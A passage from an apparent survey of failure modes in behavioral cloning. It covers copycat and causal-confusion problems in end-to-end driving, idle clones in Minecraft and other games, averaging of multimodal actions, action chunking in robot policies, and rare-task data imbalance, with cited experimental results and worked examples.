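Giving more weight to changes in action has risks. When Wen and colleagues (2021) made the weights too steep, the policy sometimes failed to stay in its lane. A demonstrator's mistake can also look like an important change, so the method might amplify errors in the recordings. Chuang and colleagues avoid choosing weights by training one part of their network to predict only the change in action, $a_t-a_{t-1}$, from past images. Copying the last action helps little with this prediction. A second part combines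 the result with the current image to choose the action.

### How scores on recordings hid the problem

The policies in these experiments often looked better when tested on recordings because they copied the previous action. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* how far this could distort a line of research. They examined nuScenes, a collection of real drives that researchers often used for testing systems that plan a path from camera images. These systems were usually scored by the distance between their planned path and the human driver's over the next three seconds.

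Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the data was straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. They then tested a small network that received only a route command and the car's motion, such as its speed and acceleration, with no images. It matched UniAD and VAD, the best planners of the time.

| Planner | Average distance from human path | Predicted paths that hit a curb |
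|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Small network without images | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| UniAD, with the car's motion | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD, with the car's motion | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| VAD, with the car's motion and blank images | 0.46 m | 3.71% |
| VAD, without the car's motion | 1.25 m | 3.82% |

Blank images reduced VAD's ability to detect objects to zero but added only 0.09 m to its average error. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images intact raised the error to 3.19 m. The blank-image test is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the speed test, because even an excellent planner would misjudge where the car will be if its speedometer were wrong.

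The curb measure that Li and colleagues introduced distinguishes more clearly between planners that use images and those that don't. But it also has a flaw, which is that a planner can score well by barely moving. When they set the speed reading to zero, VAD planned to stay almost still and its curb rate fell to 1.23%, the lowest of all.

Average scores could also get worse despite a real improvement. Li and colleagues trained a simple planner to recognize the road layout as well. Its predicted collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but in straight driving it rose from 0.40% to 0.91%. Turns made up only 13% of the evaluation scenes, so the planner's average distance from the human path rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m.

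In the 2021 experiment with speed as an input, the policy with extra weight on changes succeeded more often than the ordinary policy with past images, although its overall error on recordings was slightly higher. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes low error on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient for good driving. Given the 2021 result, "necessary" is too strong if it means that the better driver must have the lower error.

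### Confused causes or unfamiliar situations

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that these failures happen but reject the causal explanation. In statistics, a confounder distorts the relation between an input and an action, so the action predicted from observing the input differs from the action that would follow if someone set the input by hand. Spencer and colleagues found no true confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments, because the policy could observe everything relevant. Behavioral cloning would learn the right policy despite the brake light if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert.

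On this account, the problem is covariate shift that feedback makes worse. The policy relies on a feature that predicts actions well in the recordings, but its own actions then change that feature, and its errors accumulate. Spencer and colleagues concede that a cause missing from the inputs would harm the policy even with unlimited data, as the unrecorded car horn did in the earlier example.

Their analysis gives a useful way to think about a stuck car. Let $C$ be the most that the policy overvisits any situation, compared with the demonstrator. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of recorded frames, the expected number of disagreements in a run of $T$ steps is at most

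$$\min(TC\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon).$$

A human driver might be stationary at a green light in one frame in a thousand, because drivers soon pull away. A car with the inertia problem might be stationary there in half its frames, which makes $C$ at least 500. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator, estimating how much it overvisits each recorded situation, and weighting the recorded frames to match. The few frames in which the driver pulled away from a green light would then count about 500 times as much. If the estimates are accurate, the bound no longer depends on $C$, and nobody has to label new situations. But this works only if the demonstrator visited every situation the policy reaches. Otherwise, an expert still has to show the policy what to do in the situations the demonstrator never visited.

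They could not show much benefit on the standard benchmarks because ordinary cloning already performed close to the expert on most of them. On the hopping robot, for example, cloning scored 3,258 and the expert scored 3,554. They also repeated some experiments in which others had reported that cloning performed poorly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results with different networks and better optimization. This supports their view that limited networks and training cause much of the poor performance.

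Spencer and colleagues' argument requires data that covers every situation, and 90 more hours in the same small town may add very little coverage. The finding that inertia grew with more data may therefore be weaker evidence against them than it seems. They are also more convincing about what "confounding" means. The causal account still helps identify which input to distrust, and both accounts lead to largely the same predictions about driving.

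Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found another version of the problem in robotics. They train a small network to correct a larger, fixed robot policy, using the difference between a human operator's action and the policy's. They prove that if the small network also receives the policy's action, it can cancel that action, and its task becomes cloning the operator from scratch. A small network with few corrections to learn from can't clone the operator well. When the network did not receive the policy's action, two hours of human data raised success at plugging in a connector from 10.0% to 53.3%. Guo and colleagues regard the wider problem as unsolved, because each version has needed its own fix and no one has shown that the fixes transfer.

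### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

Newer driving systems still have these weaknesses. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes them partly to designs that mix the car's own motion into the network's representation of the scene. It presents a planner with a separate branch that plans from the surroundings alone, and reports that this planner relies much less on the shortcut. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists other attempted fixes, such as randomly hiding the car's past motion during training or adding reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the results of its own actions. *SAFER* (2026) still names causal confusion as a weakness of learning to drive by imitation.

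In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a test in which extrapolating a car's past motion is less useful. They took 3,888 real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and created 9,096 scenarios by keeping the same one-second history but changing the destination, so that a car that originally went straight might now have to turn left. An imitation-trained planner reached its goal in 51% of the original scenes but only 21% of the new scenarios. That drop overstates the copycat problem, because the planner did not know the destination. In a fairer version, the car always followed the one of the planner's six predicted paths that came closest to the goal, but it still succeeded in only 31% of the new scenarios.

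Adding reinforcement learning raised success on the new set to 50%, but collisions also rose from 16% to 22%, and the share of cars that left the road rose from 9% to 27%. The share that failed without crashing or leaving the road fell from 45% to almost zero. The simulator probably inflates the collision rates. Even replaying the human's own drive ended in a collision in 18% of the original scenes when the other cars followed simple driving rules instead of their recorded paths.

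Some recent systems add a language model that reasons about the scene before it acts. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested five vision-language models on videos that included accidents. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models chose correctly in 17% to 22% of cases where the right answer was to stop, compared with 59% to 83% where it was to keep going. They then trained the models to first explain how the accident could have been avoided. One model's accuracy on "stop" rose from 22% to 46%, but its accuracy on "keep going" fell from 59% to 45%.

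The models had mostly become more likely to stop or slow down. Their attention to the images hardly changed. Hiding the object that caused the accident changed their decisions about as often as hiding an irrelevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden.

*Lao Siji*, the recent closed-loop driving system whose front collisions the first section described, typically erred by going too soon. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the human driver's timing is known, the car went earlier than the human, by a median of 2.0 seconds. That fits a policy that keeps going where a person would wait, although rules about pace in its training and a minimum speed in its software may have contributed. Removing a block of additional imitation data raised its driving score by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, so more recorded driving can make a policy worse.

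## Doing nothing in video games

Behavioral cloning in Minecraft has produced a problem much like the stopped car that stays stopped. The human players in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* did nothing in 35% of their frames, because they were waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions, or away getting a glass of water. The early clones often did nothing in more than 95% of theirs.

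The clones chose a keyboard and mouse action 20 times a second, using only images of the screen. They learned from about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, which did not record which keys the players pressed. The researchers therefore trained a second network to infer the keys, using 1,962 hours of play by paid players whose keys they had logged. That network also received the frames after each action, so it could infer a keypress from its effect. The clones had a harder task because they had to choose each action before its effect appeared on screen.

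### Deleting the pauses

The researchers first tried to fix the problem by deleting idle frames (null actions) from the training data. They compared deleting none of them, all of them, only runs of three or more, and only runs of 21 or more. At 20 frames per second, the third option limits pauses to a tenth of a second, and the fourth limits them to one second.

Filtering out null actions generally helped, and it raised all the crafting rates. Deleting runs of three or more null actions worked slightly better than the other two filters. Early experiments had favored deleting every null action, so the researchers discovered this only after training their largest models, and they did not have the computing power to repeat the work.

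Filtering did not produce a competent player. The main model made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid players made 5.44. A proficient player needs about 970 consecutive actions to make a crafting table, so there are many ways to fail besides doing nothing. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the paid players were proficient and the model imitated all sorts of people from the web.

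Deleting pauses also creates a problem, because waiting is sometimes the right action and a model can't learn when to wait from data that contains no waiting. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a game-playing agent from ByteDance, makes this objection to the Minecraft filter. The objection matters for safety because pausing is one of the protective actions, and a filter that counts only null frames treats a player waiting for danger to pass the same as one who has left the room.

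### How a short pause becomes a long one

A simple model shows how a clone could turn 35% idleness into 95%. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from the Minecraft experiments. Suppose a player is always either active or idle. Let $u$ be the chance that an active player goes idle in the next frame, and let $s$ be the chance that an idle player stays idle. Over a long game, the player must start and end pauses equally often. If $x$ is the share of frames spent idle, then $(1-x)u = x(1-s)$, which gives

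$$x=\frac{u}{u+1-s}.$$

With $u=0.054$ and $s=0.9$, the player is idle 35% of the time. Now suppose a clone learns $u$ correctly but gets $s$ wrong.

| Clone's chance of staying idle | Average pause | Share of frames idle | Extra log loss per recorded frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (correct) | 0.5 seconds | 35% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 second | 52% | 0.01 nats |
| 0.98 | 2.5 seconds | 73% | 0.03 nats |
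| 0.99 | 5 seconds | 84% | 0.05 nats |
| 0.997 | 17 seconds | 95% | 0.09 nats |

An error of less than ten percentage points in one probability is enough to produce the idleness in the early clones. The error is larger in relative terms for the probability of starting to move again, which is 33 times too low in a clone with $s=0.997$. Log loss reflects this error. But the share of matching actions does not change if the test compares the player's action with the clone's most probable one, because "stay idle" is the most probable action after an idle frame in every row.

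An idle screen gives a policy few cues about when to act. Often nothing is moving, and the event that ends the pause may happen off screen, such as the player returning with a glass of water. But this missing information can't explain the whole effect, because a clone that averaged correctly over all the hidden reasons would learn $s=0.9$ and still be idle 35% of the time.

Something must therefore push $s$ too high. The network may learn the strong link between a still picture and a null action before it learns the faint signs that a pause is about to end. Or a pause that runs slightly too long may put the clone in a situation the recordings hardly cover, where it defaults to doing nothing. The Minecraft experiments did not measure $u$ and $s$ separately, so both explanations remain guesses.

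### Predicting each key separately

Some null actions had a different cause. The Minecraft researchers first used a policy that gave each key its own probability and sampled each key independently. Suppose a player always presses exactly one of five keys, each equally often. The policy correctly learns that each key has a 20% chance of being pressed. But because each key is sampled separately, the clone presses none of them in $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of frames, which the player never does.

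*Video PreTraining (VPT)* gives an example in which half the players move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop an item. Each of the four keys is therefore pressed with a probability of 50%. A model that chooses each key independently produces one of the two human combinations only one time in eight, and presses no key at all one time in 16.

The researchers replaced this design with one that assigns a probability to each of 8,641 combinations of keys, including whether the mouse moves. If it moves, a second prediction determines where. They compared the two designs on data with every null action removed. The policy that predicted each key separately still produced far more null actions than the policy that predicted combinations.

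This is good evidence that a clone can take null actions without having learned to. The training data contained none, so neither their frequency nor the copycat problem can explain the result. The extra null actions also seem to have done little harm, since the two policies had fairly similar results in the game. These null actions were probably scattered among active frames instead of forming long pauses.

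Pearce and Zhu also predicted each key separately in their Counter-Strike agent and judged that this worked well enough. They removed periods when the player stood still, and found that training on fewer of the sequences in which the player scored no kill generally helped. A version of their agent that received several recent frames at once also often got stuck in doors and corners, but a network with a longer memory mostly fixed this.

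### Giving repeated actions less weight

A developer can make pauses count for less in training instead of deleting them. In the *Game-TARS* recordings, more than 90% of actions repeated the previous one, though the figure varied by game. The paper's training loss gives full weight to the first frame of an action, half to the second, a quarter to the third, and so on. A pause of any length therefore counts for less than two frames, but the training data still includes some examples of waiting.

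This has the same kind of side effect as other forms of reweighting. After $k$ identical frames, one more repetition has a weight of $2^{-k}$ and a change has a weight of 1, so the weighting multiplies the odds of a change by $2^k$. In the illustration above, an idle player has a 10% chance of moving again in each frame. A policy that fitted the weighted data perfectly would have an 18% chance of moving after one idle frame and a 78% chance after five, and its average pause would last about three frames instead of ten.

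The weighting would also make useful repetition harder to learn. A Minecraft player has to hold down the attack button for about 60 frames to collect one log, and frames late in a long run of the same action have almost no weight. Yet the finished agent evidently can hold a button down, since it had about twice the success rate of the previous best agent in Minecraft. Its behavior late in a run probably depends on what it learned from the earlier frames and on later stages of training. The Minecraft score also reflects training on more than 500 billion tokens, so it is weak evidence of how much the weighting contributed.

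The same agent had a problem that fits frequent-action collapse more closely. After its first stage of training, it often pressed common keys such as W, which usually moves a player forward, regardless of what was on the screen or in its instructions. The developers then randomly changed the keys in the training data. In one recording, for example, X might replace W, and the instructions would define X as "move forward." The model would then have to read the instructions to find the right key. But "move forward" is still the most common action, so a model could learn to look up whichever key means forward and press it too often.

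The recordings also contained pauses unrelated to the game. The developers had asked players to explain their thinking aloud, and some stopped playing while they talked. As a result, much of the recorded reasoning was paired with null actions. A model trained on these recordings could learn to associate reasoning with doing nothing.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Player*, give repeated actions less training weight only when the repetition achieves nothing. Their demonstrators are computer programs and vision-language models that play web games, and the training system can read each game's internal state to measure progress. From the third repetition on, an action gets 35% of its normal weight if progress does not improve within five seconds. Actions just before a gain in progress can get three times the normal weight or more. In a run of waits, each gets 70% of the weight of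 the one before.

Even without human distractions, waits made up 32% of the steps in these recordings. Weighted sampling cut their share to 26%, so most of the waiting remained. Keeping it seems to have been useful. In a bowling game, the trained 4-billion-parameter model waited on 29 steps to follow the ball and destroyed 39 of 40 bricks. Before training, the same model kept switching between left and right and destroyed two. In a game about building towers, the trained model waited until it had enough gold for the next tower.

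With the same number of training examples, weighted sampling raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average progress on unfamiliar games from 23.9% to 28.6%. The smaller model improved from 20.9% to 23.4%, but scores can vary by about that much between evaluation runs. Jiang and colleagues tested all the weights together, including the bonus for progress and a limit on how much any one game contributes. The penalty for repeated actions affected only about 6% of the actions available for training, so it may explain little of the gain.

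Measuring progress is clearly better than counting repetitions because it can distinguish holding a useful button from being stuck. It would be harder to apply to protective actions. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian avoids an accident but makes no progress toward the destination, so a system that gave extra weight to progress would need a separate way to credit such actions.

### Larger models and more data

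Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* that larger models and datasets reduce reliance on the previous action. Their agent, Pixels2Play, plays a range of 3D games. It receives its past actions as well as images, which makes it easy to copy the previous action. They kept past actions as an input because the agent then played more like a person, holding keys down for several frames before switching. They found severe copying when they had little data, and also when the main network predicted each part of an action directly instead of leaving this to a smaller network.

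They first studied the problem in a toy version of the brake-light example. A network receives one input for whether there is an obstacle, one for whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three that are random noise. It should brake whenever there is an obstacle. Because obstacles last for several steps, the brake light is usually on when the network should brake. The test score is

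$$\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{obstacle, no light})-\log p(\text{brake}\mid\text{no obstacle, light}),$$

which is high when the network brakes for obstacles and ignores the light. Networks with more layers learned to do this faster, and all the networks with at least one nonlinear layer got approximately the right answer. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule can solve the task. That is a surprising failure. If the network was trained with ordinary log loss, it had no false minimum to get stuck in, so the training settings may be to blame.

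The toy task is also easier than driving because the obstacle predicts braking perfectly, so the brake light adds nothing. In the earlier log of 1,000 frames, the previous action predicted braking better than a visible obstacle did. The toy result shows that networks can learn to ignore a cue they don't need, but they may still use one that improves their predictions.

Yue and colleagues measured how much the full-size agents relied on images. In a recorded sequence, they replaced about half the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game and left the record of past actions unchanged. The score is the KL divergence between the agent's predictions before and after the swap. An agent that only copied its past actions would score zero.

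They trained agents with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 500 million frames, or 7,000 hours of play. The score generally rose with the size of both the model and the dataset, except with only 30 million frames. This supports their claim that scale makes agents use images more. It supports the idea that depth is the reason less strongly, because their 600-million-parameter model has nine layers and their 300-million-parameter model has 20.

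An agent can score high without using images correctly, because any change in its predictions counts toward the score, even a change for the worse. More confident predictions alone can also raise the score. The score kept rising even after agents had begun to overfit, fitting their training data more closely while getting worse on new data. Yue and colleagues therefore recommend considering the score together with the loss on held-out recordings.

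The score does not measure idleness either. Human evaluators counted 13 cases of agents standing idle in 72 runs of *DOOM* and *Quake*. From the smallest model to the largest, the counts were 2, 8, 2 and 1, which is too few to establish a trend. The training data may explain much of the low total. Yue and colleagues had told players to record only active play, and an automatic filter flagged recordings with too little activity. People also took over from an early agent when it got stuck, and their corrections became a small part of the training data.

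In one test, the agents did often fail to take a rare action. A maze in *Quake* has three red buttons, all of which the player must press to open a door, and the agents often missed at least one. They completed the maze much more often when given the instruction "press the red button," although there were only five runs for each condition. The agents could evidently press the buttons, but without the instruction they gave too little probability to an action that takes a moment and leaves the rest of the run looking almost the same.

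### Rare clicks and reinforcement learning

In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected gameplay recordings in which the left mouse button made up less than 1% of inputs, even though players need it to attack or pick something up in many games. They therefore sorted the training examples into overlapping groups by action and drew from those groups instead of from the whole dataset.

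Nine groups cover keyboard use, mouse movement, clicks and various combinations, and each is equally likely to supply the next training example. A tenth group, which includes waits, is one-tenth as likely as each of the others, so waits make up at most about 1% of the training examples. Four of the nine main groups contain only examples with a click, so clicks appear in at least 44% of the training examples. People click far less often than that, so a model that learned these frequencies exactly would click too much.

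After this training, the models practiced with reinforcement learning in 16 simple artificial games, where they earned rewards for things like hitting a target or reaching a flag. Minecraft was not one of these games. The table shows the success rate on 300 Minecraft tasks, 200 on combat and 100 on collecting materials.

| Model and stage | Combat | Collecting | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, before training | 11.8% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
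| After learning from recordings | 12.5% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 52.3% | 10.4% | 38.3% |
| 35 billion parameters, before training | 8.7% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| After learning from recordings | 30.3% | 9.5% | 23.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.6% | 12.0% | 41.0% |

The recordings barely improved the smaller model but tripled the larger one's success rate. Both models used the same balanced sampling, so balancing was not enough to make the smaller one competent. These results don't separate the effect of balancing from the effect of the recordings.

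Reinforcement learning could have produced the jump from 10.5% to 38.3% in at least three ways. It could have restored rare actions that cloning had lost, because it rewards a click that hits a target however rare clicks were in the recordings. It could have reduced covariate shift by letting the model practice in situations that its own mistakes create. It could also have taught the model a skill, such as aiming, that it had never learned well.

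Some of the improvement could also come from models learning to write commands correctly. When a model produced an invalid command during this training, the program made it wait, and the model lost points. Fewer invalid commands would reduce idleness even if the model attempted the same actions as before.

On a smaller set of 100 Minecraft tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in 17.7% of attempts after learning from recordings alone, 16.7% after reinforcement learning alone, and 51.7% after both. The recordings must have taught it something that reinforcement learning could build on. Reinforcement learning can only reward actions that the model tries, so one plausible explanation is that cloning gave useful combinations of keys and clicks a small probability, and rewards then raised it.

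The gains from reinforcement learning seem to come more from new skill than from reduced passivity. Nearly all the improvement was in combat, and seven of the 16 artificial games were about aiming or fighting. If the training had mainly made the agent less passive, success at collecting materials should have risen more than from 6.6% to 10.4%, although those tasks may be difficult for other reasons.

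Reinforcement learning may also have created a new habit. In the artificial games, the share of turns in which the 9-billion-parameter model used several inputs at once, such as moving and clicking together, rose from 64.7% to 93.2%. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as better coordination, which they did not directly reward. But none of the games' scoring rules deducts points for a missed shot, so a model loses no points by clicking on almost every turn.

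## Several good actions in one situation

Suppose a drone is flying toward a tree. In the demonstrations, half the people steered left around it and half steered right. Hudson and colleagues use this example to explain how a clone can fly straight into the tree, although nobody in the demonstrations did.

Write −1 for steering left and +1 for steering right. Many robot policies output a single number for each motor, and training minimizes the squared difference between that number and the demonstrator's. If a share $p$ of the demonstrators steered right and the policy outputs $f$, the average error is

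$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)(1+f)^2,$$

which is lowest at $f=2p-1$, the average of the recorded actions. With an even split, that is zero, or straight ahead.

Hudson and colleagues tested this on a simulated point that had to travel from one corner of a square to either of two others. An ordinary clone scored 758 when all the demonstrations went to one corner, 779 when they all went to the other, and 0.22 when it trained on both sets together. Their alternative trains a second network to distinguish recorded actions from other actions, and trains the policy to output the action that the second network rates as most like a recorded one. This method is mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one peak of the distribution instead of the average, and it scored 758 on the combined data.

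Flying into the tree is not frequent-action collapse, because flying straight on was never common. If 60% of people went left and the clone always goes left, a common action has become more common, but the clone has lost only variety, because either side was safe. It would be frequent-action collapse if the other 40% had gone right to avoid a branch on the left.

The difference between averaging and collapse shrinks when one action is much rarer than the other. If drivers press the throttle fully (+1) in 97% of frames that look alike to the network and brake fully (−1) in the other 3%, the average is 0.94, so the car would ease off the throttle very slightly and never brake.

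### Policies that can represent several actions

*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch et al., 2021) uses a network that takes an observation and a candidate action and outputs a number called the energy. Training lowers the energy of the recorded action relative to randomly generated alternatives. To act, the program searches for the action with the lowest energy. At the tree, the energy would be low for going left or right and higher for going straight, so the search would end on one of the two sides. This avoids the tree, but the program can still never take the less common route because it always chooses the lowest-energy action.

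On a real robot arm that pushed two blocks into two slots in either order, this method succeeded in 88.3% of trials and a squared-error policy in 55.0%. When the demonstrators always used the same order, the gap was larger (85.0% against 35.0%), although that task also had far fewer demonstrations. The largest gap, 83.3% against 6.7%, was on a task that involved pushing a block into a slot with 1 mm of clearance. Florence and colleagues attribute this gap to the abrupt changes of action the task requires. Even these early results suggest that having several valid actions was not the main difficulty.

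*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) generates actions from random noise. During training, noise is added to a recorded action, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action and the observation. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps. Different starting noise can lead to different valid actions. Across 15 tasks, the paper reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods. In one task, Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. When the robot could go around the block on either side, the policy chose each side about equally often and then kept to it.

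Flow matching, which several recent robot systems use, is closely related. It blends a recorded action $a$ with random noise $z$,

$$x_t=ta+(1-t)z,$$

and trains a network to predict the direction $a-z$ from $x_t$, the time $t$ and the observation. To act, the program starts from noise at $t=0$ and follows the predicted directions to $t=1$.

This training also uses squared error, so the network still averages. It avoids the tree because it averages over fewer possibilities as the noise clears. If the recorded actions are −1 and +1 equally often, the best estimate of the final action is

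$$\mathbb{E}[a\mid x_t]=\tanh\!\left(\frac{t\,x_t}{(1-t)^2}\right).$$

For $x_t=0.2$, slightly to the right, this value is 0.38 halfway through the process ($t=0.5$). At $t=0.8$ it is above 0.999, so the network's prediction gives almost no weight to going left. In principle, such a policy takes each route as often as the demonstrators did, and an action with a 3% probability comes from 3% of the starting noise.

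### Is this why the newer methods work?

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) suspected that the newer policies had mostly benefited from better network designs. They trained flow policies and squared-error policies with the same designs and compared them on 28 benchmarks. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, most of which required high precision.

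They also tested directly for several actions by placing the robot in Push-T where going left and going right were equally good, then sampling many actions from a flow policy. All the samples went to the same side, unlike in the example Chi and colleagues had shown. Averaging 64 samples before acting should make a policy that has learned two opposite routes fail, but success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 in Push-T and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Tool-Hang, a task with a precise insertion.

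In a third test, Pan and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations of Tool-Hang with demonstrations from a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation. Flow still did better, succeeding 72% of the time against 64%. They conclude that flow's ability to represent several actions can't fully explain its advantage. But with human demonstrations the rates were 78% and 58%, so the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. Variation in the human data may therefore explain much of the original gap, unless the policy's demonstrations were easier to copy for some other reason.

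They attribute the missing second route to sparse data. With a few hundred demonstrations and detailed observations, the data rarely include two people acting differently in nearly identical situations. A squared-error policy can then fit both routes by switching sharply between them when the observation changes slightly. In a simulated kitchen, squared-error policies completed the chores in about as many different orders as flow policies did. A policy with one fixed output per observation can therefore keep the less common behavior, although its choice may depend on details that did not matter to the demonstrators. Squared-error policies average the actions again when the data are dense, as in Hudson and colleagues' test with 2,000 runs across one small square.

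To find out what does help, Pan and colleagues built a policy with two steps. The network guesses an action, then receives the guess scaled to 90% and corrects it. In training, the second step starts from a recorded action with noise added. Both steps use squared error, so the policy represents only one action per observation, yet it roughly matched flow. On ten longer tasks from LIBERO, a simulated household benchmark, it succeeded in 82.2% of runs, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for plain squared error. Adding noise without the second step gave no benefit, and a second step without noise did worse than plain squared error.

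The three kinds of policy predicted held-out demonstrations about equally well. But in situations slightly off the demonstrated path, the flow and two-step policies chose actions more like those the experts had taken nearby, and Pan and colleagues do not know why.

This is good evidence that a robot can finish a task without reproducing the full range of human actions, but weaker evidence that nothing important gets lost. If 3% of demonstrators stopped to check something before continuing, a policy that represents only one action could drop the check, and the success rate might not change.

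### Action chunks and pauses

Most of these policies predict an action chunk, a series of consecutive actions chosen from one observation. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk before the policy receives a new observation. Chi and colleagues give two reasons for predicting chunks. A policy that samples each action separately might steer left around the tree at one moment and right at the next, while a chunk commits it to one side. Chunks also help with pauses, which are common when people control a robot remotely and are sometimes necessary, for example when pouring a liquid.

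Chi and colleagues report that policies choosing one step at a time often got stuck when run on real robots unless idle frames had been deleted from the training data. In their real-world version of Push-T, one such policy got stuck near the block in 8 of 20 runs. These policies resemble the idle Minecraft clones, although the pauses in these demonstrations often have a purpose.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) examines a pause of this kind in a drawer-opening task. The demonstrators stopped for several frames when the gripper reached the handle, perhaps to make sure it had a firm hold. Nothing visible changed during the pause, so a policy that receives only the current observation can't tell how long the pause has lasted.

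As a hypothetical example, suppose people always wait ten frames and then pull. Ten of the 11 identical observations are paired with "wait" and one with "pull," so the policy learns to wait with 91% probability. If it always takes the most probable action, it waits forever. If it samples, it waits ten frames on average, but there is a 38% chance that it pulls within the first five frames, possibly before the grip is secure, and a 14% chance that it waits for more than 20 frames. A policy that predicts a chunk of actions just before the pause can output exactly ten waits followed by a pull.

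A policy can also get the timing right by choosing each action from an older observation, made when the arm was still moving toward the handle. Lazzati and colleagues compared these approaches on LIBERO and on four tasks from Robomimic, another set of simulated tasks with human demonstrations. These are some of the results:

| Tasks | One action, current observation | Action chunk | One action, fixed delay | One action, random delay |
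|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 90 tasks | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| LIBERO, 10 longer tasks | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool-Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

The delayed policies choose a new action at every step, so committing to a series of actions can't be the main reason chunks work. Pauses can't explain everything either, because chunks also helped on tasks where the current observation predicted the demonstrator's action about as well as an older observation did.

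Lazzati and colleagues offer two further explanations. The first is that an older observation contains less of the robot's accumulated error. In their worst-case analysis, error can grow by a factor of about $2^H$ over $H$ steps for a policy that uses the current observation, but by at most about $(k+1)^{H/k}$ with chunks or delays of $k$ steps. For $H=20$ and $k=10$, these factors are roughly a million and 121. The second is that a chunking policy learns to predict each action from many different delays, so it works like a group of policies whose errors partly cancel. The success of random delays in Tool-Hang supports this. Combining separately trained networks helped even more on a two-armed task, raising success from 12.6% to 41.5%.

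Chunks reduce safety because the robot can't respond to anything new until the policy receives its next observation. Chi and colleagues found that eight steps worked best on most tasks and that longer chunks made the robot slow to react. At ten actions per second, eight steps take 0.8 seconds. A benchmark that scores only whether the drawer opens would not show that the robot failed to stop when someone reached into its path.

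### Unlimited demonstrations

Human demonstrations are expensive, so it is hard to tell whether these problems come from having too few demonstrations. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, wrote a program that demonstrates simulated tasks with human-like movement. It chooses a random plan, including the grip, speed and path, then follows it smoothly, sometimes making mistakes and recovering. The program is fast enough that a policy can train on an endless supply of new demonstrations.

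On two tasks, policies that chose one step at a time still failed almost completely, while policies that chose chunks of 25 steps (half a second) worked well. Like the car horn missing from the driving videos, the demonstrator's plan can't be determined from a single observation, so a one-step policy in effect draws a new plan at every step. When Park and Levine made the demonstrator choose a new plan at every step too, the gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed but did not close.

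Adding the previous 24 states to the input should help reveal the demonstrator's plan. It lowered the loss, but it could make the robot perform worse. The policy may have copied its previous action, or the larger input may have made unfamiliar situations more likely.

These failures are consistent with Spencer and colleagues' argument that unlimited data would be enough only if it covered every situation. Park and Levine's demonstrator keeps to a narrow range of paths, so even unlimited data from it may rarely include the positions a clone reaches by mistake.

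Success even fell by a small but statistically significant amount when Park and Levine increased the dataset from 10,000 to 50,000 demonstrations on one task and from 10,000 to 30,000 on another. The effect persisted with networks four times as large. Codevilla and colleagues had found something similar in driving and attributed it to the repetitive content of the extra hours of data. Park and Levine's larger and smaller datasets came from the same distribution, so the effect can occur without a change in content. They suggest, but have not shown, that a policy that closely fits a small dataset may stay nearer to the recorded paths.

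They also multiplied the position inputs by 10 or by 0.1, which changes none of the information. The policies had almost identical errors on recordings but very different success rates. Errors measured in the situations the policies reached predicted success better. The demonstrations are still artificial. The experiments also measured overall success, so they do not show which human actions the failing policies had lost.

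### Rare tasks and rare actions

A robot may also do badly at a task because its training data contains few demonstrations of the whole task. *Beyond the Majority* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot model on ten LIBERO tasks, with 46 demonstrations of the most common task and five of the rarest. The average success rate was 26.5%. Showing the rare tasks more often in training barely changed this rate, which ranged from 25.1% to 27.1% across the three versions tried.

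On the seven rarer tasks, the model trained on unequal data was about four times as likely to fail before reaching the object as a model trained on 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task, and 1.6 times as likely to fail afterwards. In one task, putting a bowl on top of a cabinet, reducing the demonstrations from 47 to eight lowered success from 52% to zero.

Besides making some tasks rare, the unequal dataset was about a third of the size, which also lowered success. Success on the most common task fell from 79% to 57% even though it kept all 46 of its demonstrations, so demonstrations of one task evidently help with others.

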